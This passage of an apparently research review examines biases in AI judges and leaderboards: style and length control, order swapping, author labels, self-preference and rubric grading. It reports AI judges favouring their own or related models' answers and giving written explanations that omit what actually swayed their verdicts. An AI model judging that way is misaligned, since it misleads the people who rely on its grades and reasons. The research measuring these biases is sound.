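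The test also leaves out the models that moved most on Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which applies style control by default. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Neither model has a matching entry in the Epoch index, and neither does Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which stayed 4th. Other evaluations are the reason many people would find GPT-5.3 more plausible in 1st place than in 47th. Two of Google's models do have entries, and style control moved their ranking further from Epoch's. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the higher Epoch score (155 against 140), but it ranked ten places below Gemini 2.5 Flash before the adjustment and fifteen below after it.

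The result was the opposite for Arena's human rankings. Formatting control brought Compar:IA's ranking slightly closer to all four versions the researchers tried, by 0.008 to 0.072, but again every interval includes zero. So at most, the adjustment may make one group's votes a better predictor of another's.

### The case for style control

Training reward models provides better evidence for the adjustment. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models of three sizes on up to 15 million pairs of forum answers, using the forum's votes as preferences. On tests with objectively right answers, the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, improved steadily with more training, while the smallest didn't improve at all. On tests of subjective preference, the 72-billion model seemed no better than one with 7 billion. *WorldPM* then added Arena's four style features to the prediction,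 so that both models got the same help from style. The larger model now did better, except on labels written by GPT-4, where it stayed slightly behind.

Adjusting for style made a large difference to Arena's votes and GPT-4's labels but hardly any to labels from trained annotators who followed guidelines. If length and formatting were reliable signs of quality, careful annotators should have rewarded them too. This suggests that casual voters and AI judges give style more weight than it deserves, although the comparison isn't exact because each group labelled different answers.

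Another reason to control for style is its effect on developers. Dubois and colleagues argue that a feature such as length may predict good answers only until developers optimise for the benchmark. Developers can add words more easily than substance. Length control greatly reduced how much a model could gain on AlpacaEval by being told to write more, which is useful even if some long answers deserved their wins. However, it also means the benchmark gives less credit to a model that has become more thorough.

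Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish the raw and adjusted ranks together and state which features the adjustment removes. A model that ranks 3rd on one list and 24th on the other owes much of its position to features that go with heavy formatting. A reader who wants well-organised answers may prefer the raw rank, while someone who feeds the answers into another program may not care about bold text. For a reader who only wants to know which model is better, the gap between the ranks measures the uncertainty.

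### Experiments that hold content fixed

To find out whether style itself wins votes, researchers have to change the style and leave the content alone. This is easy for markdown, because an arena could randomly strip bold text and headers from some answers and compare the win rates. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang announced plans for randomised trials in 2024, and two years later Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling on arenas to run such experiments. Zilinskas's group predicts that formatting will matter more after one exchange than after several, if its main function is to guide the reader's eye.

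Length is much harder to isolate, as an experiment with practising lawyers illustrates. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so no regression could have separated quality from length. The researchers therefore kept each excellent document and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the new version was 1,800.

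The same lawyers then compared the pairs again. Over 300 judgements, the share preferring the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Yang and colleagues split the original advantage into a part Q that doesn't depend on length and a part L that reverses with it:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about two thirds of the advantage was associated with length. The 95% interval for that share is wide, roughly 44% to 94%. The lawyers clearly responded to the change, but the experiment reversed the lengths without holding the content fixed, so the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis.

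The double rewrite of Reber and colleagues, described in the first section, deals with one part of this problem, the rewriter's side effects. Suppose that a reward is the sum of f(c), which depends on the cue and on features that rewriting leaves alone, and g(u), which depends on everything else the rewriter might alter, such as typos and tone. Take a short answer y, its longer rewrite y′, and y″, the result of shortening y′ again. The two possible comparisons are

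$$R(y') - R(y) = [f(1) - f(0)] + [g(u') - g(u)]$$

$$R(y') - R(y'') = [f(1) - f(0)] + [g(u') - g(u'')]$$

The last bracket in each line contains the side effects. In the lower line they average to zero over many answers, as long as they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The reward must also be a sum of this kind. The method would fail, for example, if the reward model penalised typos more heavily in long answers.

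In one published example, the reward model ArmoRM scored a forum answer about video games, typed without capital letters, at 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and the re-shortened one scored 0.147. Comparing the longer version with the original (a single rewrite) puts the effect of length at 0.038, while comparing it with the re-shortened version (a double rewrite) puts it at 0.007. About four fifths of the apparent reward for length in this example was therefore for tidier writing.

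Reber and colleagues also tested the method on a classifier that rates film reviews as positive or negative and whose ratings should not depend on length. They selected the reviews so that long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. Simply comparing long and short reviews showed a length effect that grew with this imbalance, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. On real reward models, the simple comparison overstated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated the effect of sentiment. A reward model built to correct an earlier model's length bias improved less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

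Those simple comparisons were cruder than a leaderboard's regression, which at least accounts for which model wrote each answer, but both have the same basic weakness. Double rewriting also works for pairwise preferences, so researchers could apply it to an AI judge or show the rewritten pairs to human voters.

GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, but a longer answer has to include either new information or padding. An experiment on length therefore needs to measure both kinds of rewrite separately, much like Soumik's padded and truncated pairs. A leaderboard could then set its length coefficient to the measured effect of padding instead of estimating it from the votes, and models would lose points only for length that added nothing.

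## Do swapping the order and hiding the author remove those biases?

Order and authorship are the easiest biases to test because an answer's place in the prompt and the author named beside it can change without altering a word of the answer, whereas making an answer longer always changes something else about it. The remedies follow from these tests: judging every pair in both orders and leaving out the authors' names. Each works on the cue it targets, but neither affects cues inside the answer, and some judges favour writing from their own model family even when they aren't told who wrote it.

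### Judging each pair twice

The evaluator shows the judge answer A followed by answer B, then shows the same answers with B first in a separate request. The evaluator matches each verdict to the answer it refers to, since "the first one" means A in one request and B in the other. The evaluator can then either average the two scores or count a win only if the same answer wins both times (and a tie if the verdicts disagree).

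Both rules go back to 2023. The researchers who built MT-Bench used the tie rule, and *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* averaged each answer's scores over the two orders, a method it called balanced position calibration. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) say these two papers documented the problem early and describe balancing positions as the usual response.

Suppose a judge's true preference for A is 0.3 in log-odds, and whichever answer comes first gets a bonus of 0.8. The log-odds of a verdict for A are then 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 with A first and 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 with B first. For any preference t and bonus b,

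$$\ell_{AB} = t + b, \qquad \ell_{BA} = t - b, \qquad t = \frac{\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BA}}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_{AB}-\ell_{BA}}{2}$$

Averaging the two orders recovers the preference of 0.3, which is a 57% chance for A. A wins in one order and B in the other, so the tie rule records a tie and discards that preference. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *BayesJudge* and point out that one order alone can't separate preference from bonus. A reading of 1.1 could equally come from a preference of 1.1 and no bonus.

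Averaging log-odds requires the judge's probabilities, or enough repeated runs to estimate them. If the judge only names the more likely winner, it names A once and B once, and those two votes also average to a tie.

If the judge instead picks at random according to its probabilities, A wins both times in 28% of cases, B wins both times in 16%, and the other 56% are ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives A 56%, which is also the average of its chances in the two orders. On a leaderboard that counts ties this way, the tie rule therefore gives the same average score as averaging the votes. It does worse than averaging when a system has to choose one answer to show a user or to train on.

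Averaging votes or probabilities still understates preferences when the bonus is large. With a bonus of 3, A's average chance of being chosen would be 51%, although the judge's true preference for A corresponds to 57%.

### What swapping assumes

The calculation works only if the bonus is the same in both orders. It also counts anything that stays with an answer when the order is swapped as part of the preference. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the first example.

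| | A first | B first | Average | Tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 0.3, bonus 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | Tie |
| Bonus only 0.2 when B is first | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | A wins |
| A also has bold text worth 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | A wins |
| Preference 2.0 instead of 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 | A wins |

When the bonuses for coming first are unequal, the average is off by half the difference between the bonuses. With bold text, the average includes the full 0.6, because A keeps its formatting in both positions. The judge now picks A in both orders, so its verdict looks more reliable than before, but only because the bold text raises the true preference for A from 0.3 to 0.9, which is more than B's bonus of 0.8 for coming first.

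The same judge's position bonus can reverse when the kind of text changes. Brocai and Becker had GPT-5.4-mini compare pairs of school reading texts and pairs of student essays. Among the pairs where its verdict depended on the order, it favoured the first text in 97% of the reading pairs but only 3% of the essay pairs. Swapping the order accounts for this because it measures the effect on each pair. Subtracting a bonus estimated on reading texts would have made the essay verdicts worse.

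Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates one order effect per judge, and its results held up when only 5% of the comparisons had a swapped copy. The estimated effects differed between judges in size and direction. Unlike full swapping, this method relies on each judge's order effect being reasonably stable across the dataset.

With more than two answers, the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 6 for three answers to 120 for five. Rotating the list puts each of five answers in every position once with only five requests, although most answers keep the same neighbours.

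Scoring one answer at a time doesn't eliminate order effects either. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a prompt lists the possible scores, or the criteria, affects the score a judge gives. The effects varied between the six judges. The researchers' remedy is again to balance the positions, so that each score appears equally often in each place.

### How strong order effects still are

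Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare answers from 4,000 Arena battles in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in both orders in 89.4% of battles, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 85.8% and GPT-6 Luna in 78.5%. Random variation could explain part of the disagreement between orders, but not for Flash-Lite. Han and Kim ran the two-order procedure three times on about 500 battles, and Flash-Lite's combined verdict on each battle was the same all three times.

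Other recent tests found much larger effects. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers answers containing advertising, swapping the order changed an average of 31.4% of verdicts across eight judges, and 24.4% of the most stable judge's verdicts. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's verdicts were contradictory on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini's on 78.7% in another.

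When a judge reverses more than 50% of its verdicts after the answers are swapped, chance is an unlikely explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a judge picks its preferred answer with probability p, regardless of order, two independent verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. The four open-weight judges in the study reversed 55.4% of verdicts overall, and Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would have about the same reversal rate as Gemma 2.

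The bias does more damage when the answers are close. In the log-odds example, a bonus of 0.8 can reverse a preference of 0.3 but not one of 2.0. On Brocai and Becker's reading texts, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts when the texts swapped places, but its ranking matched the teachers' about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept 78%. A ranking of 200 texts contains many easy comparisons, an advantage that a leaderboard of closely matched models doesn't have.

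The verdicts that the tie rule discards are mostly little better than guesses. *Will the Judge Flip?* compared judges' verdicts with the reference labels in JudgeBench, a test set for AI judges. When swapping the order changed the winner, the verdict from one order was right 47% to 51% of the time, no better than chance. Stable verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of pairs, so roughly a third of the verdicts that passed the swap test were still wrong. Swapping can also do harm on clear-cut pairs, as discussed in the section on warnings and self-critique.

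Han and Kim's rankings show that AI judges can still disagree with human voters after swapping. Every system appeared equally often in both positions, yet GPT-6 Luna's ranking of nine systems had a Kendall correlation of only 0.17 with the ranking from human votes. The correlation was 0.67 for Opus 5.5, the most consistent judge, and 0.89 for Flash-Lite, which was less consistent. Human votes are an imperfect standard, but a simple preference for the first or second position can't explain these differences.

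### Swapping the author labels

Experiments on attribution also keep the text fixed. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum ELI5 and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair they added a label for each text, such as "Response 1 was written by a human expert in the field", then swapped the labels and ran the prompt again. Six judges had to pick a winner and give a reason.

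The verdict shift is the difference in how often the first text won under the two labellings. If it won 65 times when labelled as new and 35 times when labelled as old, the shift is 30 points. Verdicts that move in opposite directions cancel out, so the number that changed can be higher than the shift. The table gives the shifts for stories and, in brackets, the share of explanations that mentioned the label.

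| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over AI | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

With 100 pairs, a shift of a few points could be chance, but most of these shifts are far larger. Gender labels had no consistent effect, and neither did labels for black and white authors. On the factual questions, the label "expert" shifted GPT-4o's choices toward an answer by 18 points and "human" by 7, both compared with an unknown source. A date or a claim of expertise can be legitimate evidence when a judge can't check an answer. That justification is weaker for a short story, because the judge can assess the text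 directly.

A judge's written explanations are a poor guide to what influenced its verdicts. Claude 3 Haiku's verdicts on stories shifted by 71 points depending on the dates, but none of its explanations mentioned them. On factual questions, Qwen3 mentioned the ethnicity label in 46% of its explanations, though its verdicts shifted by only 3 points. An audit that searched the explanations for mentions of dates or ethnicity would have missed Claude 3 Haiku's bias and raised a false alarm about Qwen3.

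*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) compared AI judges with people. It used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in many styles, and a GPT-4 version of each. Raters chose the passage that better fitted the style, with no author labels, true labels or reversed labels. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14. The table shows how often raters chose the AI's version, and the last column averages the two labelled conditions.

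| Raters | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels | Average with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 47.0% |
| 14 AI models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 52.8% |

The labels shifted people's judgments by 13.7 points and those of the 13 AI models by 34.3. The generic labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect on the models, so Queneau's fame doesn't explain the models' shift.

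One exercise forbids the letter "e", and GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The AI judges chose that version in 11 of 38 runs when it was labeled correctly and in 23 of 36 when the label named a human author. People chose it less often under the human label, 6 times out of 33 compared with 12 out of 31 under the correct one. The samples are small, but anyone can check the rule violations by counting letters.

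In every row, the last column is close to the result without labels. Swapping the labels and averaging would therefore do roughly what hiding them does, but would take twice as many judgments. If judging the answer doesn't require the author's name, the simplest correction is to delete the name.

### When the judge knows the style

Deleting the author's name may not hide who wrote an answer, because a model can sometimes identify its own writing. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each of five models judged its own answer against another model's, in both orders. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, judges that identified an answer as their own were more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

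Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges recognised their answers less often and picked the rival's correct answer more often. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer, which suggests that the shift didn't happen just because the edits made the answers worse.

They next had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference and self-recognition both rose, whereas self-preference should have fallen further if style were the whole explanation. The judge could still tell the answers apart by what they claimed, and it favoured the one that matched its own answer. A model that chose option C when answering a question will often still rate C as correct when grading it, and a paraphrase that preserves the meaning can't change that.

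In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control to separate self-preference from error. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much less often the judge chose it. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. On Mahbub and Feng's reading task, two of the three retested judges chose other models' wrong answers more often than their own.

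Most of the wrong votes therefore had little to do with who wrote the answer, and disguising the author wouldn't prevent them. However, some larger models still preferred their own answers. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 62.0%, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so Awuni and colleagues compared the support a model family's answers got from that family's judge with the support they got from the other three judges. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, a lift of 7.6 points. The lifts for all four families were between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have made Qwen look twice as biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's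 were worse.

Familiar wording may partly explain the family effect. Each word piece in text from the judges' own family was about twice as predictable to them as in other families' text. Controlling for predictability in a regression reduced the family effect by 61%, although this doesn't prove that predictability caused the effect.

Order swapping makes this bias look smaller than it is, because a pair whose verdict reverses counts as a tie and adds nothing to the measured preference for either family. Among pairs with stable verdicts, Awuni and colleagues measured a lift of 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 overall. Qwen contributed far more of the stable pairs than Gemma, so they are not a random sample and 21.1 is not a corrected estimate. The bias's size also varies with the task. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only a slight preference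 for stories from the judge's own family. Rubrics don't reliably prevent self-preference either, as the next section explains.

### Judges from other families

The obvious remedy is to use a judge unrelated to the models under test, or a panel in which no model family dominates. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of pairwise outcomes changed when one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, compared with a panel balanced across families.

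It can be hard to tell which models are related, though. Developers often train new models on text from existing ones, and *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favour "student" models trained on their text. Even a judge from another company may have generated the training data for one of the models it grades.

Han and Kim's judges saw no system names, but Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Flash-Lite still favoured their own provider's systems more than human voters did. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated Anthropic's systems lower than voters did, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna showed no preference for OpenAI but strongly favoured Anthropic. All five judges rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did. Combining judges from different companies can't cancel a preference they all share. The majority vote of these five matched the human ranking less closely (0.78) than Haiku or Flash-Lite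 did alone (0.89).

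## Does judging by a rubric reduce bias?

A rubric changes what a judge looks for in an answer, unlike swapping the order of the answers or hiding the author's name. It replaces one overall verdict with a list of specific questions, such as whether a medical answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Bold text or a confident tone should sway a judge less on a question like that than on which answer is better. Rubrics can make verdicts more accurate, but judges may still favour their own answers, even on items that a computer program could check.

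### From criteria to a score

An expert or a language model first writes a list of criteria, often a separate list for each question. The judge then decides whether an answer meets each one, either in separate requests or for the whole list in one pass. Software adds up the verdicts. In the version that *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes, each criterion is worth some number of points, and the score is

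$$s = \frac{\sum_i p_i v_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

where p is the number of points for a criterion and v is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Some rubrics give negative points to criteria that describe faults. Suppose a medical answer earns 6 points for recommending an ambulance and 4 for listing warning signs, but loses 5 for suggesting an unsafe dose. Its score is (6 + 4 − 5)/10 = 0.5. If all criteria have the same positive weight, the score is simply the share that the answer meets, the formula that Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026), in *Prosa*, adopt for chats in Brazilian Portuguese.

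Some prompts list criteria but still ask for one overall verdict, a strategy covered in the section on warnings and self-critique.

### When splitting the verdict helps

Suppose an answer fails all ten items of an equally weighted rubric, but its confident tone makes the judge wrongly pass each item with probability 0.05. On average, the score rises by 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the errors are independent, the judge will pass three or more items only 1.2% of the time. If a single favourable impression instead determines every verdict, the average rise is still 0.05, but the judge gives full marks 5% of the time and zero the rest of the time.

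Most cases lie somewhere in between. For K items with error probability q and a correlation ρ between the errors, the variance of the score is

$$\text{Var}(s) = \frac{q(1-q)}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big]$$

With the numbers above, the standard deviation is 0.07 if the errors are independent, 0.13 if their correlation is 0.3, and 0.22 if they all coincide. Adding items lowers the variance, but never below q(1 − q)ρ.

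Splitting the verdict into rubric items doesn't by itself reduce the average shift. A model whose answers all have that tone gains the same 0.05 however many items the rubric has. A rubric lowers the average shift only if the tone affects the judge's answers to specific questions less than it affects an overall verdict.

Judges do let their impression of one item affect how they mark the next, which is called the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had six inexpensive models grade Brazilian school essays on five skills. When a judge gave all five marks in one request, the marks had a median correlation of 0.31, even after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's strictness. The median fell to 0.16 when each skill had its own request. If these correlations came entirely from errors, the formula above implies that separate requests would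 cut the standard deviation of the total's error by about 14%. Human graders also show the halo effect. On English essays that both people and AI judges had marked, no AI judge showed a stronger effect than the worse of two trained raters.

The halo effect also depends on how precise the rubric is. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that judges of creative writing gave similar marks on every dimension even when the writing was objectively weaker on one of them. The effect was smaller in a role-playing task whose rubric specified exact deductions. Agreement between rubric items can therefore be misleading. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that clustered errors can raise a rubric's internal consistency, a common measure of reliability.

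### Self-preference on objective items

The most direct test of rubrics against a known bias is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026). Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families each answered the questions in three benchmarks and judged all twelve sets of answers. Two of the benchmarks have objectively correct verdicts. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. For LiveCodeBench, the researchers turned 5,685 software tests for 177 programming problems into rubric items, and the judge decided whether a program would pass each test. The third, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. It has no answer key, so the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, one from each family.

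They measured how often a judge wrongly passed items that an answer had failed. Dividing this rate for the judge's own answers by its average rate for other families' answers gives a self-preference ratio:

$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\text{average of } O(J,G) \text{ over unrelated models } G}$$

O is the rate of wrong passes, J is the judge, and G is the model that wrote the answer. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows results on LiveCodeBench for the largest judge in each family, except for OpenAI, where it uses GPT-5. The last column gives the ratio when all five judges vote on that model's programs.

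| Judge | Tests its own programs passed | Wrong passes, own programs | Wrong passes, other families | Ratio, judging alone | Ratio, committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.2% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3 235B | 83.4% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 63.7% | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 0.48 |

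GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts right, and had by far the highest ratio. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two clearly. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.53, based on only 32 failed items.

A strong programmer's rare bugs may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, using only tests that both models' programs had failed. The ratio was still between 5.5 and 12.3. But two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and a model that misunderstood a problem when writing its program may misunderstand it again when judging. Roytburg and colleagues controlled for this by substituting another model's wrong answer, and most of the apparent self-preference disappeared. Pombal and colleagues also found some evidence that it matters whether a judge recognizes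 its own program. Among nine open-weight judges, the ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't.

On HealthBench, most ratios were close to 1, and the Llama judges' ratios were below 1. These ratios probably understate the bias, because every judge's family had a vote in the reference verdicts. Removing the judge's own family from that vote raised GPT-5's ratio from 1.54 to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.00 to 1.26. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 than its general leniency would explain, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. Self-preference was stronger on items about communication and emergency referrals than on most others, although the estimate for communication is very imprecise. It was also slightly stronger on criteria that describe a fault.

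On IFEval, the nine open-weight judges also compared answers in pairs and gave single overall scores, with the same criteria in the prompt each time. Self-preference was much stronger in the pairwise comparisons, but about the same with a rubric as with a single score. The benefit therefore seems to come from judging one answer at a time, not from dividing the judgment into rubric items. Judges showed slightly more self-preference when they saw the items one by one than when they saw them all together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away a failure. Asking about each item separately may therefore weaken the halo effect without making a judge any fairer to other models' answers.

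### What a committee removes

A majority vote limits the influence of any one judge's favouritism. On LiveCodeBench, the committee reduced the ratio for four of its five members, and GPT-5's fell from 20.15 to 4.18. On IFEval, GPT-5's ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.10 and Qwen's from 1.30 to 1.19, but none of the IFEval changes was statistically clear.

The remaining 4.18 is probably not all self-preference. GPT-5 has only one vote, so at least two other judges had to make the same mistake. The committee was also most lenient towards the best programmer and least lenient towards the two weakest, as one would expect if better models' bugs are harder to find. On tests that every model's program had failed, the judges wrongly passed the same programs more often than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

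Pombal and colleagues attribute the committee's benefit mainly to accurate members. Their regression doesn't show this, because it predicts the members' individual self-preference, not the committee's. In groups of more accurate judges, the members' individual self-preference ratios were higher on average.

Even very different kinds of judges make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors on criteria with graded levels, the three language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Combining judges never clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

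### Exam grading with official answers

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, reached a more favourable conclusion. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded every answer three times, using the official answer and marking criteria where the exam board had published them. The Luna judges gave Luna's answers an average score of 0.874 and Sonnet's 0.886. The Sonnet judges gave Luna's answers 0.861 and Sonnet's 0.864. Both groups rated Sonnet's answers slightly higher, but the gap was smaller among the Sonnet judges, so there was no sign of self-preference.

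The studies' results differ partly because they measured the bias differently. Pombal and colleagues counted wrong passes only among failed items, while Lin averaged scores over all answers. GPT-5's programs failed about 6% of the tests, so wrongly passing 38% of those failures instead of 2% would raise its overall pass rate by about 2 percentage points. This 20-fold ratio would appear as a difference of about 0.02 on Lin's scale, which a study of 24 questions could easily miss. Lin also tested only one model per family, so the study can't separate self-preference from other differences between the two models.

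Lin's judges also had an official answer for most questions, whereas a judge on LiveCodeBench had to work out what a program would do. In a further test on twelve questions, Lin removed the criteria but kept any official answer. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers, barely changed (0.880 to 0.888). Removing the official answers as well lowered it to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074. So most of the benefit of Lin's rubrics came from the official answers.

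Lin's evidence on length is weaker. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Sonnet's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as Luna's, and their average scores were nearly equal (0.868 and 0.875). Lin concludes that the judges rewarded coverage, not length. That is plausible, but if Sonnet's answers were slightly worse, a bonus for length could have made up the difference. Scoring padded copies of the same answers would have shown whether the judges rewarded length itself.

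Human graders aren't a neutral standard for length either. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), human scores on one set of essays correlated with length at 0.71, and the AI grader's scores depended less on length.

### One item at a time or the whole checklist

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested which way of using a rubric gives more accurate verdicts. Their benchmark has 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a real model's answer, one criterion and a label for whether the answer meets it. They ran two judges on a sample of these, having them check each criterion in a separate request or the whole checklist at once, with or without writing out their reasons first. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that were met and on those that weren't. Guessing would give 50%.

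| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, verdicts only | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| Whole checklist, with reasons | 69.9% | 70.4% |
| One item at a time, verdicts only | 69.0% | 75.5% |
| One item at a time, with reasons | 77.4% | 82.2% |

However, the benchmark's construction favours separate requests. Four models first judged whole checklists, and only the criteria they disagreed on were kept. The four then judged each of these criteria alone, and where they agreed, their verdict became the label for an "easy" case. GPT-4.1 was one of the four, so its 95.7% on easy cases with separate requests, compared with 79.8% with whole checklists, partly measures agreement with itself. Two other models labelled the hard cases after reading the four judges' reasons. On those cases, the advantage of separate requests, with reasons, was 4 points for GPT-4.1 and 5 for Qwen. In a sample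 of 160 cases, people agreed with 85% of the labels.

Separate requests with written reasons also made different judges' scores more similar. Three judges scored the same model's answers on another benchmark. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they judged whole checklists without giving reasons, and from 62% to 74% with separate requests and reasons. So part of the bias in a benchmark score depends on the choice of judge, and the better procedure reduced that part by about half. But Pan and colleagues didn't test any cues, such as length or tone, so their accuracy figures don't show whether separate requests make judges less sensitive to them.

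The instructions used to build the benchmark have about five criteria each, so judging each criterion separately takes about five times as many requests as judging the whole rubric at once. The cost rose less in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, to about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google judges and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek's. Changes in how a third-party service routed and billed requests may have affected the DeepSeek figure.

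### How bias gets back in

A rubric shifts part of the judgment from the grader to whoever writes the items. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose correct answer is Canberra, graded with one item for correctness and two for style. An answer that says Canberra but ignores the style items scores 1/3, while a wrong answer in the preferred style scores 2/3. The scores would be biased toward style even if the judge marked every item correctly.

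Reading a rubric is a poor way to find bad criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked DeepSeek V4 Flash which version was better. It chose correctly 38% to 72% of the time when it read only the rubrics, and 73% to 91% when it compared answers written to satisfy each version. To find unnecessary criteria, the paper has a model write the best answer it can that violates a criterion, then edit the answer to meet it. If the edit doesn't improve the answer, the criterion is removed.

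Even experts' rubrics can misrank documents when their points are added up. In the experiment with lawyers, Yang and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 grade the legal documents by rubric. The average points for merits rose from 9.4 for intermediate documents to 9.9 for good ones and 10.3 for excellent ones, but the average deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent documents came last, perhaps because they were longer and gave the grader more to find fault with. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, notes that the lawyers' pairwise choices put the three levels in almost perfect order, while their rubric scores barely did. But the lawyers' choices also depended heavily on length, so this isn't clear evidence that pairwise judging is better.

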